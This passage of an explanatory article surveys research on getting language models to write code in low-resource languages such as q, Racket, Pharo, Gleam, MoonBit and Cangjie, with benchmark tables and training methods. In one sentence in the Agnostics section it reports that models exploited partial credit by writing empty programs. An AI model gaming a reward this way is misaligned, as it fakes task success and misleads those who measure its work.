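In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote four programs for each problem. The team tried several reward schemes, including one that added the share of tests passed to a bonus of 2 for passing all of them. Suppose a problem has five tests, and the four programs pass zero, one, two and five of them. Their rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 3, with an average of 0.9, so training strongly favours the last program. Partial credit also lets the model learn from problems where none of its programs passes every test.

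Reinforcement learning improved every model except the smallest, which usually got worse. The 32-billion-weight model gained more when it wrote out its reasoning before the code, while the 14-billion-weight model did slightly better without this step. The table shows each model's pass@1 score before training and after all stages. The post-training scores for all but the largest model are approximate because they are calculated from the published differences between each model and Claude Opus 4.

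| Size of Qwen 2.5 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | about 0% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | about 16% |
| 7 billion | 0.0% | about 31% |
| 14 billion | 0.7% | about 39% |
| 32 billion | 6.6% | 59% |

The largest model scored 29.5 points higher than Opus 4, the best general model in the main comparison. Hogan and colleagues also say that even their smallest model beat GPT-4.1, but this is hard to reconcile with a score near zero. Many companies could afford this training, since every stage can run on a single machine with eight H100 processors. Fine-tuning the largest model took 12 to 15 hours.

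The size of the lead depends heavily on the test. In the same month, KX released its own benchmark, QEval, made up of the 164 HumanEval exercises adapted to q, with checked solutions. KX's *Q Evaluation Harness* (2025) gives these scores for single attempts and for the best of ten.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's model | 45.1% | 62.6% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.7% | 59.1% |

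On this test the specialised model was only slightly ahead of xAI's Grok 4 with one attempt and well behind it with ten. Hogan and colleagues had left Grok 4 and other reasoning models out of their main comparison and run them only under a tight token limit. Their model also scored lower on KX's exercises than on their own, while Sonnet 4 scored higher. Part of the 29.5-point lead therefore probably came from training on the same kind of puzzle as the test. Including only puzzles that a version of Qwen 2.5 had managed to translate may have helped too.

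Neither test resembles the daily work of most q programmers, who mainly query and analyse databases. The official solution to the h-index puzzle sorts the citation counts and then checks one value at a time in a loop, much as a Python program would. If the counts are in a list `c`, an experienced q programmer might write

`sum (desc c)>=1+til count c`

For the counts 3 0 6 1 5, the part to the right of `>=` gives 1 2 3 4 5, and `desc c` sorts the counts into 6 5 3 1 0. Comparing the two lists gives 1 1 1 0 0, which sums to 3, the correct h-index.

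Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that their models learned the Python-like style. In their experience, models given only continued pretraining often answered general questions about q better than the finished ones. The team later trained a 72-billion-weight model without fine-tuning. According to Morgan Stanley's *qqWen-72B-RL*, it did well enough after pretraining to go straight to reinforcement learning, and the team hoped this would make its q less like Python. But reinforcement learning still requires problems, and if they are the same kind of puzzles, the reward depends only on passing the tests, not on good q style.

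### Agents and skill files in q

Some q programmers were already connecting agents to q. In a thread on KX's forum, *Have you tried LLM coding assistants with q/kdb+?*, one user wrote that models understand q's concepts but struggle with its syntax and idioms. The user had built a tool that let Claude Code run q, so it could keep trying until the code worked.

In 2026, KX extended QEval to measure the effect of agents, turning each exercise into a short working session for a coding agent. Rich reports that the leading models solved roughly 50% of the exercises when they gave a single answer and more than 80% when they worked as agents.

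Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 80.7% at pass@10 and 87.2% as an agent. The agent's advantage is larger than this 6.5-point gap, because it has to settle on one final answer, while pass@10 counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts is correct.

KX then looked at the mistakes agents kept making and wrote skill files to prevent them. Some of the advice is about running q from a script, because agents often started it in a way that only works when a person is typing commands. Another common mistake is putting a slash on a line of its own, which in q starts a comment that continues until a line with only a backslash. Such a line near the top of a file can comment out the whole program. With the skill files, the agents' scores rose to about 85%, and they no longer spent the start of each session working out how to run q.

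The results for individual models show how uneven the benefit was. A dash means that KX doesn't give a figure.

| Agent's model | Without skill files | With skill files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.4% | 94.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 70.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 37.2% |

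GPT-5.5 solved ten more of the 164 exercises with the skill files, which is about the smallest difference a test of this size can reliably detect. Opus 4.8 solved two more and Opus 5 solved three fewer, which could easily be due to chance. Rich says Fable 5 also gained almost nothing. The strongest models probably knew most of the advice already, or could quickly discover it by running q. Opus 5 failed only four exercises without the skill files, so it had very little room to improve.

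Even with an agent's tools and the skill files, Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from 2025, solved only 37.2% of the exercises. Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, solved 70.1%. A company that uses a cheap model for q can't expect a skill file to make up the difference. But KX gives no scores for either model without the skill files, so it's unclear whether the files helped weaker models more or less than they helped GPT-5.5.

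### How far to trust the QEval scores

Progress in q between 2025 and 2026 was clearly large, but the scores from the two years don't measure it exactly. The best 2025 result, Grok 4's 74.3%, was a pass@10 score, unlike the 2026 agent scores, and KX has since changed its grading program. The rise from 74.3% to 97.6% therefore reflects better models, the use of agents, a different measure and a different grader. For the same reason, the 62.6% that Morgan Stanley's model scored in 2025 isn't directly comparable with the agent results, and KX hasn't tested that model as an agent.

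QEval is also now too easy and too public to be useful for comparing the best models. The Python versions of its exercises have been online since 2021, and KX published the q versions with solutions in August 2025, so newer models may have seen those solutions in training. KX also has a commercial interest, since it sells the platform that q runs on and customers will find q more attractive if AI can write it.

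KX also reports that the best models solve only about 80% of a harder problem set it is developing, which includes the database queries common in financial analysis. Nobody outside the company can check this figure yet, because the problems are not public. But they are closer to what q programmers do at work than HumanEval's exercises, so 80% is probably a better guide than 97.6% to how an agent would do on a real project.

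KX's engineers also used agents with the skill files to build software that takes in and distributes market data. Experienced q developers designed the system and reviewed the code. The agents wrote fluent q and much of the supporting infrastructure, and Rich found them most useful for testing, which often saved more time than the code they wrote. The agents had trouble designing a gateway that takes a user's query, passes it to several running processes and returns a combined answer without blocking other users. This required deciding how the processes should work together, which QEval's short exercises don't test.

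## Racket, R, Pharo and other languages with little public code

Anyone can download and run Racket, R or Pharo for free, whereas ABAP needs an SAP system and most q code belongs to financial firms. But these open languages have little public code for models to learn from. R is a language for statistics, Racket is a descendant of Lisp often used in university teaching, and Pharo is a modern version of Smalltalk, an object-oriented language from the 1970s. The first version of The Stack, a code dataset from 2022, had 64 GB of Python but only about 1 GB of OCaml, another functional language, and half a gigabyte of Racket and its parent language, Scheme. Because the languages are free, researchers can run as many generated programs as they like, and they have mostly used this to create the missing training data.

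### Translating tested Python functions

In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023), Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues first tried two simpler remedies. They trained StarCoderBase-1B, a small open coding model, for longer on the existing public code. Its scores barely rose in Racket and OCaml and fell in Lua. They also had the 15-billion-parameter version write its own Racket examples, starting from five human-written ones. Four of the five new programs had bugs. One used a function that returns a character's code instead of its numeric value, so the digit 7 would count as 55.

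Their solution, MultiPL-T, starts from Python, which the model writes much better, and uses tests to catch bad translations. It has six steps.

1. Software searches 22.3 million public Python functions for ones that have a written description, return a value and need only Python's standard library. After it drops unfinished code and known benchmark problems, 432,361 remain.
2. A model writes five sets of tests for each function. The software runs them, discards the tests that fail, and keeps a function only if the remaining tests exercise at least 90% of its lines. This leaves 133,168 functions.
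3. The model translates each function into the target language 50 times, or 100 times for OCaml. Its prompt contains the description, the function's first line in the new language and the original Python.
4. An ordinary program, not a language model, translates the tests, so it can't invent a wrong answer.
5. The software runs every translation, keeps those that pass all the tests, and removes near-duplicates.
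6. The surviving functions become the training data for supervised fine-tuning.

The second step also helps remove functions with misleading descriptions. In one example, the function is described as counting the letter X, but the code counts Y. Because the model is given both the description and the code, some of its tests check for the number of Xs, and those tests fail.

This process produced between 37,592 (R) and 48,194 (Lua) functions per language. The table shows pass@1 on translated HumanEval exercises before and after fine-tuning, with a separate copy of each model fine-tuned for each language.

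| Language | StarCoderBase 15B | Code Llama 34B | Code Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6.9% → 19.9% | 18.3% → 27.4% | 23.2% → 29.3% |
| Racket | 11.8% → 21.0% | 15.9% → 29.1% | 21.9% → 33.1% |
| R | 10.2% → 17.3% | 18.2% → 25.5% | 23.0% → 28.5% |
| Julia | 21.1% → 35.2% | 31.8% → 43.5% | 41.9% → 44.5% |
| Lua | 26.6% → 31.0% | 38.1% → 43.9% | 41.7% → 44.9% |

StarCoderBase 15B wrote all the translations, yet training on them improved larger and better models. This was possible because the tests removed most of its mistakes. The reported gains are probably a little too high, since the team measured each model after every pass through the data and reported its best score. Making the data took about 10,000 hours on a high-end processor, though anyone can now reuse it.

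The models also picked up some Python habits. Two experienced Racket teachers graded the style of 70 working programs from the small model, 35 written before fine-tuning and 35 after, without knowing which were which. The average grade fell from 89.5% to 85.2%, partly because the fine-tuned model more often used loops where a Racket programmer would use recursion. Every training example was a single function that depends on no other code. On 14 new problems that required existing types, helper functions or outside libraries, the 15-billion-weight model improved from 28.4% to 41.3% in Racket but fell from 50.6% to 42.9% in OCaml.

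### Later ways of making and checking data

MultiPL-T can use a Python function only if at least one of its 50 or 100 translations works. According to Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, at least one translation worked for about 30% of the functions. Someone also has to write a program that translates the tests into each new language, and that program can handle only basic types of data.

Their own method, Agnostics, avoids both the translation and the language-specific tests. It turns each exercise into a request for a complete program that reads text and prints text. The exercise on non-prime numbers, for example, becomes a request for a program that reads 10 and prints "True". The same test works in every language. To add a language, a developer only has to write four or five lines explaining how to install and run it, plus a short prompt. The prompt for R explains how to read input, because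 R has three ways of doing this and only one works everywhere. For Fortran and OCaml, the team showed some faulty programs to a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, asked it what the programmer had misunderstood, and put its advice in the prompt. This took about an hour per language.

The training is reinforcement learning, mainly on 5,369 problems from programming contests. A program earns a reward only if all its outputs are correct. The team considered giving partial credit to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong answer, and found that models tended to exploit this by writing empty programs. In August 2025 the team reported that in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, a model with 4 billion weights performed as well as open models with 16 to 70 billion.

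*Selective Left-Shift* (2026) combines synthetic training data with reinforcement learning. One model writes programs and repairs them using the compiler's messages, and a smaller model learns the syntax from these programs. Reinforcement learning with input and output tests then improves the smaller model's problem-solving. The smaller model has 8 billion weights and runs on one consumer graphics card, so a company could use it without sending its code to anyone else. The method also worked for Ballerina, a language for connecting online services.

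### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages: No Silver Bullet*, tested whether training on the MultiPL-T data works better than adding help to the prompt, and found no single best approach. They used three sizes of DeepSeek Coder, two of Code Llama, and GitHub Copilot, which at the time ran on OpenAI's Codex model.

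Without any help, the six models averaged 57.3% on HumanEval exercises in Python, 47.4% in Java, 43.8% in Lua, 36.5% in Julia, 23.1% in R and 18.7% in Racket. The amount of public code doesn't explain this order. R had 16,000 GitHub repositories with at least ten stars and Julia had 6,000, yet every model did better in Julia.

Some of R's low scores may come from the tests. One exercise asks for all the strings in a list that contain a given piece of text. DeepSeek Coder 33B solved it in Python and Lua, but its R program returned a vector instead of a list, and a null value when nothing matched. This was an error, since the task asked for a list. But R programs usually hold a series of strings in a vector, and the exercise requires a list only because it was first written for Python.

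The team then tried five remedies in R and Racket. Three changed only the prompt. One added two solved exercises, another added two Python functions with their translations, and the third added a list of rules for converting Python. The other two remedies fine-tuned the models on the MultiPL-T data, one of them after extra training in translating from Python. The table gives pass@1 for the models with no remedy, with two solved exercises in the prompt, and with fine-tuning on the MultiPL-T data alone. It has no fine-tuning result for Copilot because nobody outside GitHub could fine-tune that model.

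| Model | R, alone | R, examples | R, fine-tuned | Racket, alone | Racket, examples | Racket, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | 13.9% | 14.1% | 16.7% | 7.0% | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 29.6% | 30.9% | 26.4% | 20.4% | 24.6% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 30.2% | 38.3% | 25.3% | 32.5% | 36.2% | 28.0% |
| Code Llama 7B | 13.9% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
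| Code Llama 13B | 15.2% | 19.7% | 16.6% | 14.8% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 32.7% | 41.1% | – | 24.3% | 25.7% | – |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the smallest model's score in Racket, while examples hardly helped that model. Examples helped the 33-billion-weight model in both languages, but fine-tuning made it worse. Pairs of Python functions and their translations were the most reliable addition to the prompt, improving every model except the smallest by 0.9 to 6.3 points. The conversion rules were the least useful and often lowered scores. The extra training in translation made almost no difference.

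Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that a small model can't interpret a long prompt but has so few weights that even a small dataset can train them. A large model can interpret the prompt, but 40,000 short functions are too few to adjust all its weights usefully, so fine-tuning mostly disrupts what it has already learned.

The second half of this explanation is doubtful. Cassano and colleagues also fine-tuned a DeepSeek Coder model with 33 billion weights on their Racket data, and its score rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, so the data were sufficient for a model of that size. They started from the base model, while the later team used the version that DeepSeek had already trained to follow instructions. The harm probably came from overwriting some of that training, or from the fine-tuning settings, which the later team left at their defaults. Developers who fine-tune a large model may do better to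 start from the base version.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores show how the remedies compare and not what a programmer can expect now.

### Help from related languages

Julia may have beaten R because it looks more like the popular languages. Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, tried to measure this kind of resemblance for 19 programming languages, though R, Racket and Julia were not among them. They chose 21 features that all the languages share in some form, such as loops, error handling and classes. GPT-4o then wrote 100 short examples of each feature in each language, 39,900 in all. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that similar texts get similar numbers, processed every example. Averaging the results gave one vector v for each language, and the team compared languages a and b with the formula

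Similarity(a, b) = ½ + ½ cos(v_a, v_b)

The similarity formula converts a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, into a value between 0 and 1. Under this formula, 19 languages can't all have average similarities below 0.47, but the highest published average is 0.39, for Go. The published values must involve some further scaling, so their order is more informative than their size.

Grouping the most similar languages produced six families.

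| Family | Languages |
|---|---|
| C family | C, C++, Java, Swift |
| Modern mixed-style languages | Rust, JavaScript, Dart, Go, Kotlin, PHP |
| Scripting languages | Python, Visual Basic, AppleScript |
| Ruby and Raku | Ruby, Raku |
| Older teaching and scientific languages | Fortran, Pascal |
| Functional languages | Haskell, Scala |

To find out whether training on a popular related language helps, the team fine-tuned StarCoderBase on 1,500 pairs of code and descriptions in either Java or Python. They then tested it on Kotlin, Swift, Haskell and AppleScript. Java training improved the model's descriptions of code by 5.7 to 19.8%, and Python training by 7.1 to 16.2%. When the model searched for code that matched a description, the gains were 5.1 to 11.4% with Java and 4.9 to 17.6% with Python. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise a score from 10 to 12. Swift and Kotlin benefited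 more from Java, and AppleScript more from Python.

Most of these gains probably have little to do with similarity between the languages. Even the less suitable language improved results by about 5% or more, perhaps because the examples showed the model what a good description looks like. The benefit of choosing a similar language is only the difference between the Java and Python results. Neither task involved writing code.

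Similarity had a small effect in a separate experiment that did involve writing code. The team trained Llama 2 7B on ten languages one after another. When the languages were ordered from the closest to English to the most distant, the model averaged 28.0 on CodeBLEU, which compares generated code with a reference solution. It averaged 26.9 to 27.3 with random orders and 26.5 with the reverse order.

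Similarity may matter more for translation, on which MultiPL-T depends. Translating Python into five other popular languages by way of Go raised the share of correct programs by an average of 4 percentage points over direct translation. But the software tested each Go version before the model continued, so some of the gain may come from that check. JavaScript also resembles many of the other languages, but it made a poor intermediate step because it doesn't state the types of its data. Cassano and colleagues found that including the original Python in the prompt raised the chance of at least one correct translation in 50 attempts from 34.7% to 56.8% in Racket, but lowered it from 26.1% to 23.9% in OCaml. They suspect that OCaml is too different from Python for the original to be a good guide.

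### Making examples from documentation

Many languages have good documentation even when they have little public code. Excel's formula language is an extreme case, since millions of people use it but their spreadsheets are mostly private. *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages* (McKenna, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned its documentation into training examples.

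For each of the 100 most used of Excel's 505 functions, they gave GPT-4o the official help page and ten random tables from Wikipedia. GPT-4o picked a table that suited the function, then wrote a question about the table, an explanation and a formula, with one example for each of the function's inputs. For MATCH, which finds the position of an item, it chose a table of Olympic medals and asked where Chile comes in the list of nations. The answer was `=MATCH("Chile", B2:B101, 0)`, where the final 0 asks for an exact match.

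GPT-4o scored only 58.2% on an Excel test, so the team couldn't trust its formulas. They ran each one and discarded those that failed. They also had GPT-4o answer the same question in Python and kept an example only if the two answers agreed, as about half did. The comparison allows for differences between the languages. For example, if Chile were fifth in the list, Excel would return 5 and Python would return 4, because Python counts from 0.

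This check improved the training data. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B answered 46.95% of questions about Wikipedia tables correctly before fine-tuning. It reached 52.11% after training on 6,440 examples whose formulas ran, and 54.93% after training on the same number of examples that had also passed the Python check. Some wrong examples must remain, since GPT-4o could misread a question the same way twice.

Retrieval, which puts the help pages in the prompt instead, brought only modest improvements, even when the prompt contained exactly the right pages. McKenna and colleagues trained fairly small models, so this fits the pattern in R and Racket. But in q, the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 gained a lot from a short guide and some examples.

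*Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (Singh, Hasanbeig and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compares four techniques that require no training: retrieval, agents, feedback on the generated code, and tool calling, in which the model runs other software and gets back the result. Tool calling was especially effective in low-resource languages and worked better there than in popular ones. Popular languages benefited more from agents and retrieval, probably because the models already handled those languages well. The large gains that agents made in q need not contradict this, because much of their advantage came from using a tool for running q.

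### A completion model for Pharo

Programmers also use models for code completion, in which the editor suggests the next few words as they type. A suggestion has to arrive within about a second, which leaves no time for an agent to look things up and test its work. Pharo's own editor suggests only one token at a time. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to complete longer pieces of code. They were still developing a plugin to use such models in the editor.

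Pharo had about 2,000 public repositories in February 2026, roughly a tenth as many as Racket. It also differs from the popular languages in basic ways. Nearly everything in a program is a message to an object, including `if`, and Pharo does arithmetic from left to right, so `2 + 3 * 4` is 20. Its programmers work on code inside a running system instead of in files. When they publish it, Pharo writes it in a format called Tonel, which mixes the code with labels and other information that a model could mistake for part of the language.

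The team found 748 Pharo repositories with a licence that clearly allows reuse. They dropped those that wouldn't load in any of the five most recent versions of Pharo or didn't use the Tonel file format. The remaining 415 contained 387,159 methods, the short blocks of code that make up a Pharo program. For training, the team used only repositories created before June 2024, and kept 22 newer ones for testing. They also removed any method that shared eight consecutive tokens with a test solution. They used a parser they had written for Pharo to separate the code from the rest of each file.

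Training had two stages. In the first, continued pretraining, the model predicted the whole text of a quarter of the methods from left to right. In each of the others, the software removed one complete unit of syntax, 3 to 10 tokens long, and the model had to fill the gap using the code on both sides. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the gap could start anywhere, even partway through a word, and ran to the end of the statement. This is closer to editor use, where programmers stop typing at any point.

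The base models were four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and Mellum, which has 4 billion. For comparison, the team also tested two much larger general models from 2025, Qwen3 Coder, with 480 billion weights, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each task removed a piece of a solution to a HumanEval problem or to an exercise from Exercism, a website for learning programming. The model had one attempt to fill the gap, and the completed program had to pass its tests.

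| Model | HumanEval, whole units | Exercism, whole units | HumanEval, random start | Exercism, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, original | 71.1% | 68.6% | 45.2% | 36.1% |
| Same, after stage one | 89.1% | 84.8% | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| Same, after both stages | 89.0% | 85.8% | 52.8% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, after both stages | 83.7% | 78.1% | 51.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 92.0% | 90.4% | 45.1% | 36.9% |
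| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1% | 91.8% | 51.5% | 41.1% |

The specialised 7-billion-weight model beat both large models on gaps that started at random places, although it led Claude by only 1 to 2 points. Both large models did better on gaps that matched whole units of syntax. Filling random gaps must take more than knowing Pharo, since the first stage of training taught the specialised model more Pharo but made it much worse at them. The second stage gave it practice with random gaps, which the large models may never have had. That practice is still an advantage for someone who only wants good suggestions in an editor.

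Before training, about two-thirds of the models' failures were syntax errors. In one exercise, the program checks whether any three numbers in a collection add up to zero, and the missing piece was `(aCollection at: i)`, which fetches one of the numbers. The original models often left out the opening bracket, which made the program invalid. The trained 7-billion-weight model got it right in all 20 attempts. Across the five models, training reduced syntax errors by a third on average.

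A second test used code from real projects. The software removed pieces of code that programmers had added to the 22 newer repositories and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely each model's suggestion matched the original text. It then repeated the test with other methods from the same change added to the prompt.

| Model | No other code | Methods from the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised 3B | 58.7 | 77.8 |
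| Specialised 7B | 60.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 52.5 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 | 83.0 |

Both small models beat Qwen3 Coder, but Claude was clearly the best. Kier and colleagues note that Claude may have seen these repositories in training, since it did well even when given no other code. Adding the same number of random methods from the project raised the specialised 7-billion-weight model's score to only 65.7, so relevant code helped more than randomly chosen code. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the test could include methods that the programmer hadn't yet changed when they wrote the missing piece.

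The small models are fast enough to use on a good personal computer. The 3-billion-weight model took 0.6 to 0.7 seconds per suggestion on two recent Apple processors and 0.5 seconds on a gaming graphics card. The team stored the larger model's weights less precisely to fit it into 4.4 GB of memory, which lowered its score on the exercises by only 0.6 points. It took 0.5 seconds on the graphics card but 1.3 on the Apple processors, so the 3-billion-weight model is the better choice for most programmers. Building the parser, the dataset and the tests took far more work than training the models, but the team can reuse all three when a better base model comes out.

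## Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie, new languages with almost no training data

Pharo has had decades to build up its small stock of public code. A language released in the past two or three years has had little time to do so, and most of the code written in it is newer than the training data of the models that researchers test. This makes it easier to tell why a model improves. A model that gets better at R after reading a manual may just be making better use of R it had already learned. If it starts near zero in a new language, any improvement has to come from the documentation, examples or training that the researchers supplied.

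The tasks are mostly old Python exercises that the models can already solve, so these experiments measure how well a model picks up a new language rather than how well it solves problems. They have to be run soon after a language is released, before models have trained on much of its code. Huawei first released Cangjie, its language for HarmonyOS apps, in June 2024. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 45% of a set of Cangjie exercises without help, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8% for Qwen3-Max. Claude had almost certainly seen some Cangjie in training, so a high score from it is weaker evidence that it can learn a language from documentation.

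### Tests for Gleam and MoonBit

Gleam, a functional language with strict types, is designed for programs that do many things at once and reached version 1 in March 2024. MoonBit, a general-purpose language aimed at cloud computing, got a public compiler in December 2024. Giagnorio and colleagues spent about 340 hours building tests, which include 154 exercises from HumanEval and 355 from MBPP, a similar Python collection. They took a harder set from McEval, which has different tasks for each of 40 programming languages. They pooled its 385 hard tasks, removed duplicates, tasks without tests and tasks tied to one language, and translated the remaining 227 into all nine languages in their study. Gleam's creator checked 50 of the Gleam translations and mostly suggested style improvements.

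GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and Qwen3 32B then attempted every task ten times. On the two easier sets, they solved between 5% and 20% of the tasks in the new languages without help, but some of those tasks, such as computing the volume of a cube, require almost no knowledge of the language. The prompt for that task supplies the function's first line in MoonBit, and the model only has to add `return l * l * l;`, which would also be correct in Java. On the hard set, no model solved more than about 1% of the tasks.

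### Examples, documentation and further training

The team first tried two ways to help the model without changing it. In one, software found the five existing functions most similar to the task and put them in the prompt. In the other, GPT-4o mini wrote a plan for the task, turned each step into a question such as "How to sort a list?", and summarised the documentation passages that best matched each question.

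They also trained models on public code from 2,159 Gleam repositories and 262 MoonBit ones. Supervised fine-tuning used functions with written descriptions, while continued pretraining used whole files and the official documentation. The table shows how Qwen2.5-Coder 32B did on the hard tasks with each remedy.

| Remedy | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.0% |
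| Five examples | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Manual written for these tests | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Continued pretraining | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Continued pretraining plus instruction weights | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Examples worked slightly better than retrieval overall, winning 15 of 24 comparisons across models, tests and languages. GPT-4o reached 8.1% on the hard MoonBit tasks with examples and 6.1% with retrieval. To check whether either remedy failed because the search missed something the model needed, the team wrote a manual for each language that covered everything the tests required. A real user couldn't do that without knowing the tasks in advance. The manual raised Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score from 11.0% to 32.5% in MoonBit and from 6.5% to 15.6% in Gleam, but it barely helped with the hard Gleam tasks. Poor searching was therefore not the main obstacle for this model.

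MoonBit has the higher score in every row of the table, although the team had about half as much MoonBit text to train on. MoonBit's developers designed it with language models in mind, and its function definitions resemble those of Rust, which the models handle well. Such similarity seems to reduce the amount of training data a language needs.

Continued pretraining clearly beat fine-tuning, but much of its advantage came from having more text. The team had 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit for continued pretraining, but only 3.6 million and 0.5 million for fine-tuning, because most functions in public code have no usable description. Fine-tuning brought the larger gain in q, where the q training team had only 1.6 million tokens of raw text but had built tested examples resembling its benchmark. The better choice probably depends on which kind of data a company can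 get.

The models also made different kinds of errors in the new languages. Giagnorio and colleagues count an error as syntactic if the program breaks the language's grammar, and as semantic if the program is grammatical but crashes or fails a test. Without help, most failures in both new languages were syntactic, from about two-thirds for GPT-4o to 90% for o3-mini in Gleam. The share was below 10% in most of the established languages.

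With five examples in the prompt, syntax errors still caused most failures in Gleam. In MoonBit, they caused about half of the two Qwen models' failures, while about two-thirds of the two OpenAI models' failures were semantic. The OpenAI models had apparently learned more of MoonBit's grammar from the examples. After either kind of training, syntax errors caused fewer than 20% of failures in each language.

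### Restoring the ability to follow instructions

Earlier research had found that continued pretraining on raw text makes an instruction model, one already trained to do what users ask, worse at following instructions. Giagnorio and colleagues therefore trained the base model, but programmers need an assistant that can handle requests phrased in many ways.

Training the base model to follow instructions from the beginning would be expensive, and developers seldom publish the data for it. The team used simple arithmetic instead. If W stands for all of a model's weights, the new model is

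W_new = W_language + (W_instruction − W_base)

W_language is the base model's weights after continued pretraining on Gleam or MoonBit. The part in brackets is the change in weights from the developer's instruction training. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruction model and 0.46 after training on Gleam, instruction training added 0.03, so the new weight is 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49. The calculation takes little computing power, but it requires the weights of both the base and the instruction model, so it doesn't work with closed models.

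Combining the weights raised Qwen2.5-Coder's Gleam score on HumanEval from 33.0% to 56.2%. It solved 32.6% of the hard MoonBit tasks, about the same as the 33.0% it solved in Racket without help, but it solved 70.6% in Python. A smaller model, Qwen3 8B, improved from 18.6% to 51.9% on the same Gleam test. With this method it generally did better than the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 did with examples, retrieval or fine-tuning, but it gained nothing on the hard MoonBit tasks.

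The smaller model's syntax errors in MoonBit also rose from 545 to 1,863 after the weights were combined, although its semantic errors fell by more than that. The larger model's syntax errors fell from 645 to 171. Constrained decoding, which SAP used for ABAP, could block syntax errors, but Giagnorio and colleagues left it for future work.

The results are good evidence that combining the weights improves code, but weaker evidence that it restores the ability to follow instructions. The team measured only coding scores, and the prompts always contained a description and the function's first line. The instruction models had probably also received more training in coding, which could explain part of the gain. The team didn't try continued pretraining on an instruction model, so it's unclear how much damage that would have done in these languages.

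### Building a curriculum from a grammar

Some languages have even less public code than MoonBit. Translating tested Python functions produced useful training data for Racket and OCaml, but this method fails if the model can't write a single working translation. *CodeRise* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the language's formal grammar, a precise set of rules for what counts as a valid program. One rule might define an `if` statement as the word `if`, a condition and a block of code in braces.

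Their method has two stages. In the first, the model writes programs with the full grammar as a guide, so it doesn't need prior training on the language. A model tends to write many similar programs by default, so the software adds variety by choosing among the language's library modules with deliberately unequal probabilities. In the second stage, the team fine-tunes the model and has it write increasingly complex programs without the grammar. The difficulty adapts during training, and the model debugs its programs over several rounds.

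Wen and colleagues tested the method on Tengo, a small scripting language, and Janet, a relative of Lisp. They report that it clearly outperformed other methods, both with and without training. For Tengo, they used versions of HumanEval and MBPP as well as new tests of their own, but for Janet they used only their own tests.

### Cangjie with a summary, retrieval or an agent

A team adopting a new language may not have the data, computing power or time to train a model, so in *CangjieBench*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested only methods that don't change the model's weights. They translated 248 Python tasks into Cangjie by hand, 164 from HumanEval and 84 from ClassEval, where the model has to write a whole class and every method must pass its tests.

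The study tested six models, released between December 2024 and late 2025, using four approaches. Each task came in two forms, a written description and a Python solution to translate into Cangjie. In direct generation, the model received only the task. In the second approach, it also received a short summary of Cangjie's syntax, covering 20 topics such as variables, strings and loops. In the third, it received material retrieved from either the official documentation or public Cangjie code. In the fourth, a coding agent chose what to look up in the documentation and revised its work over many steps.

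These are the pass@1 scores for three of the models. Each is the average of the HumanEval and ClassEval scores.

| Approach | Task given as | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | Description | 4.3% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| | Python | 6.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% |
| Syntax summary | Description | 53.8% | 42.4% | 35.1% |
| | Python | 38.1% | 35.8% | 31.9% |
| Retrieved code | Description | 31.3% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
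| | Python | 30.1% | 20.6% | 12.7% |
| Retrieved documentation | Description | 26.4% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| | Python | 24.5% | 25.4% | 14.2% |
| Agent | Description | 77.6% | 35.4% | 20.9% |
| | Python | 76.7% | 39.6% | 25.1% |

The syntax summary beat both kinds of retrieval for all six models when they worked from a description. It adds only 2,146 tokens to a request, or about 0.4 cents at $2 per million input tokens. Retrieval often failed because it relied on matching words. A model trained on almost no Cangjie can't produce the right search terms, and a request to take the first part of a string may share no words with the code that does it. The collection was also small, so many library functions appeared in it once or not at all.

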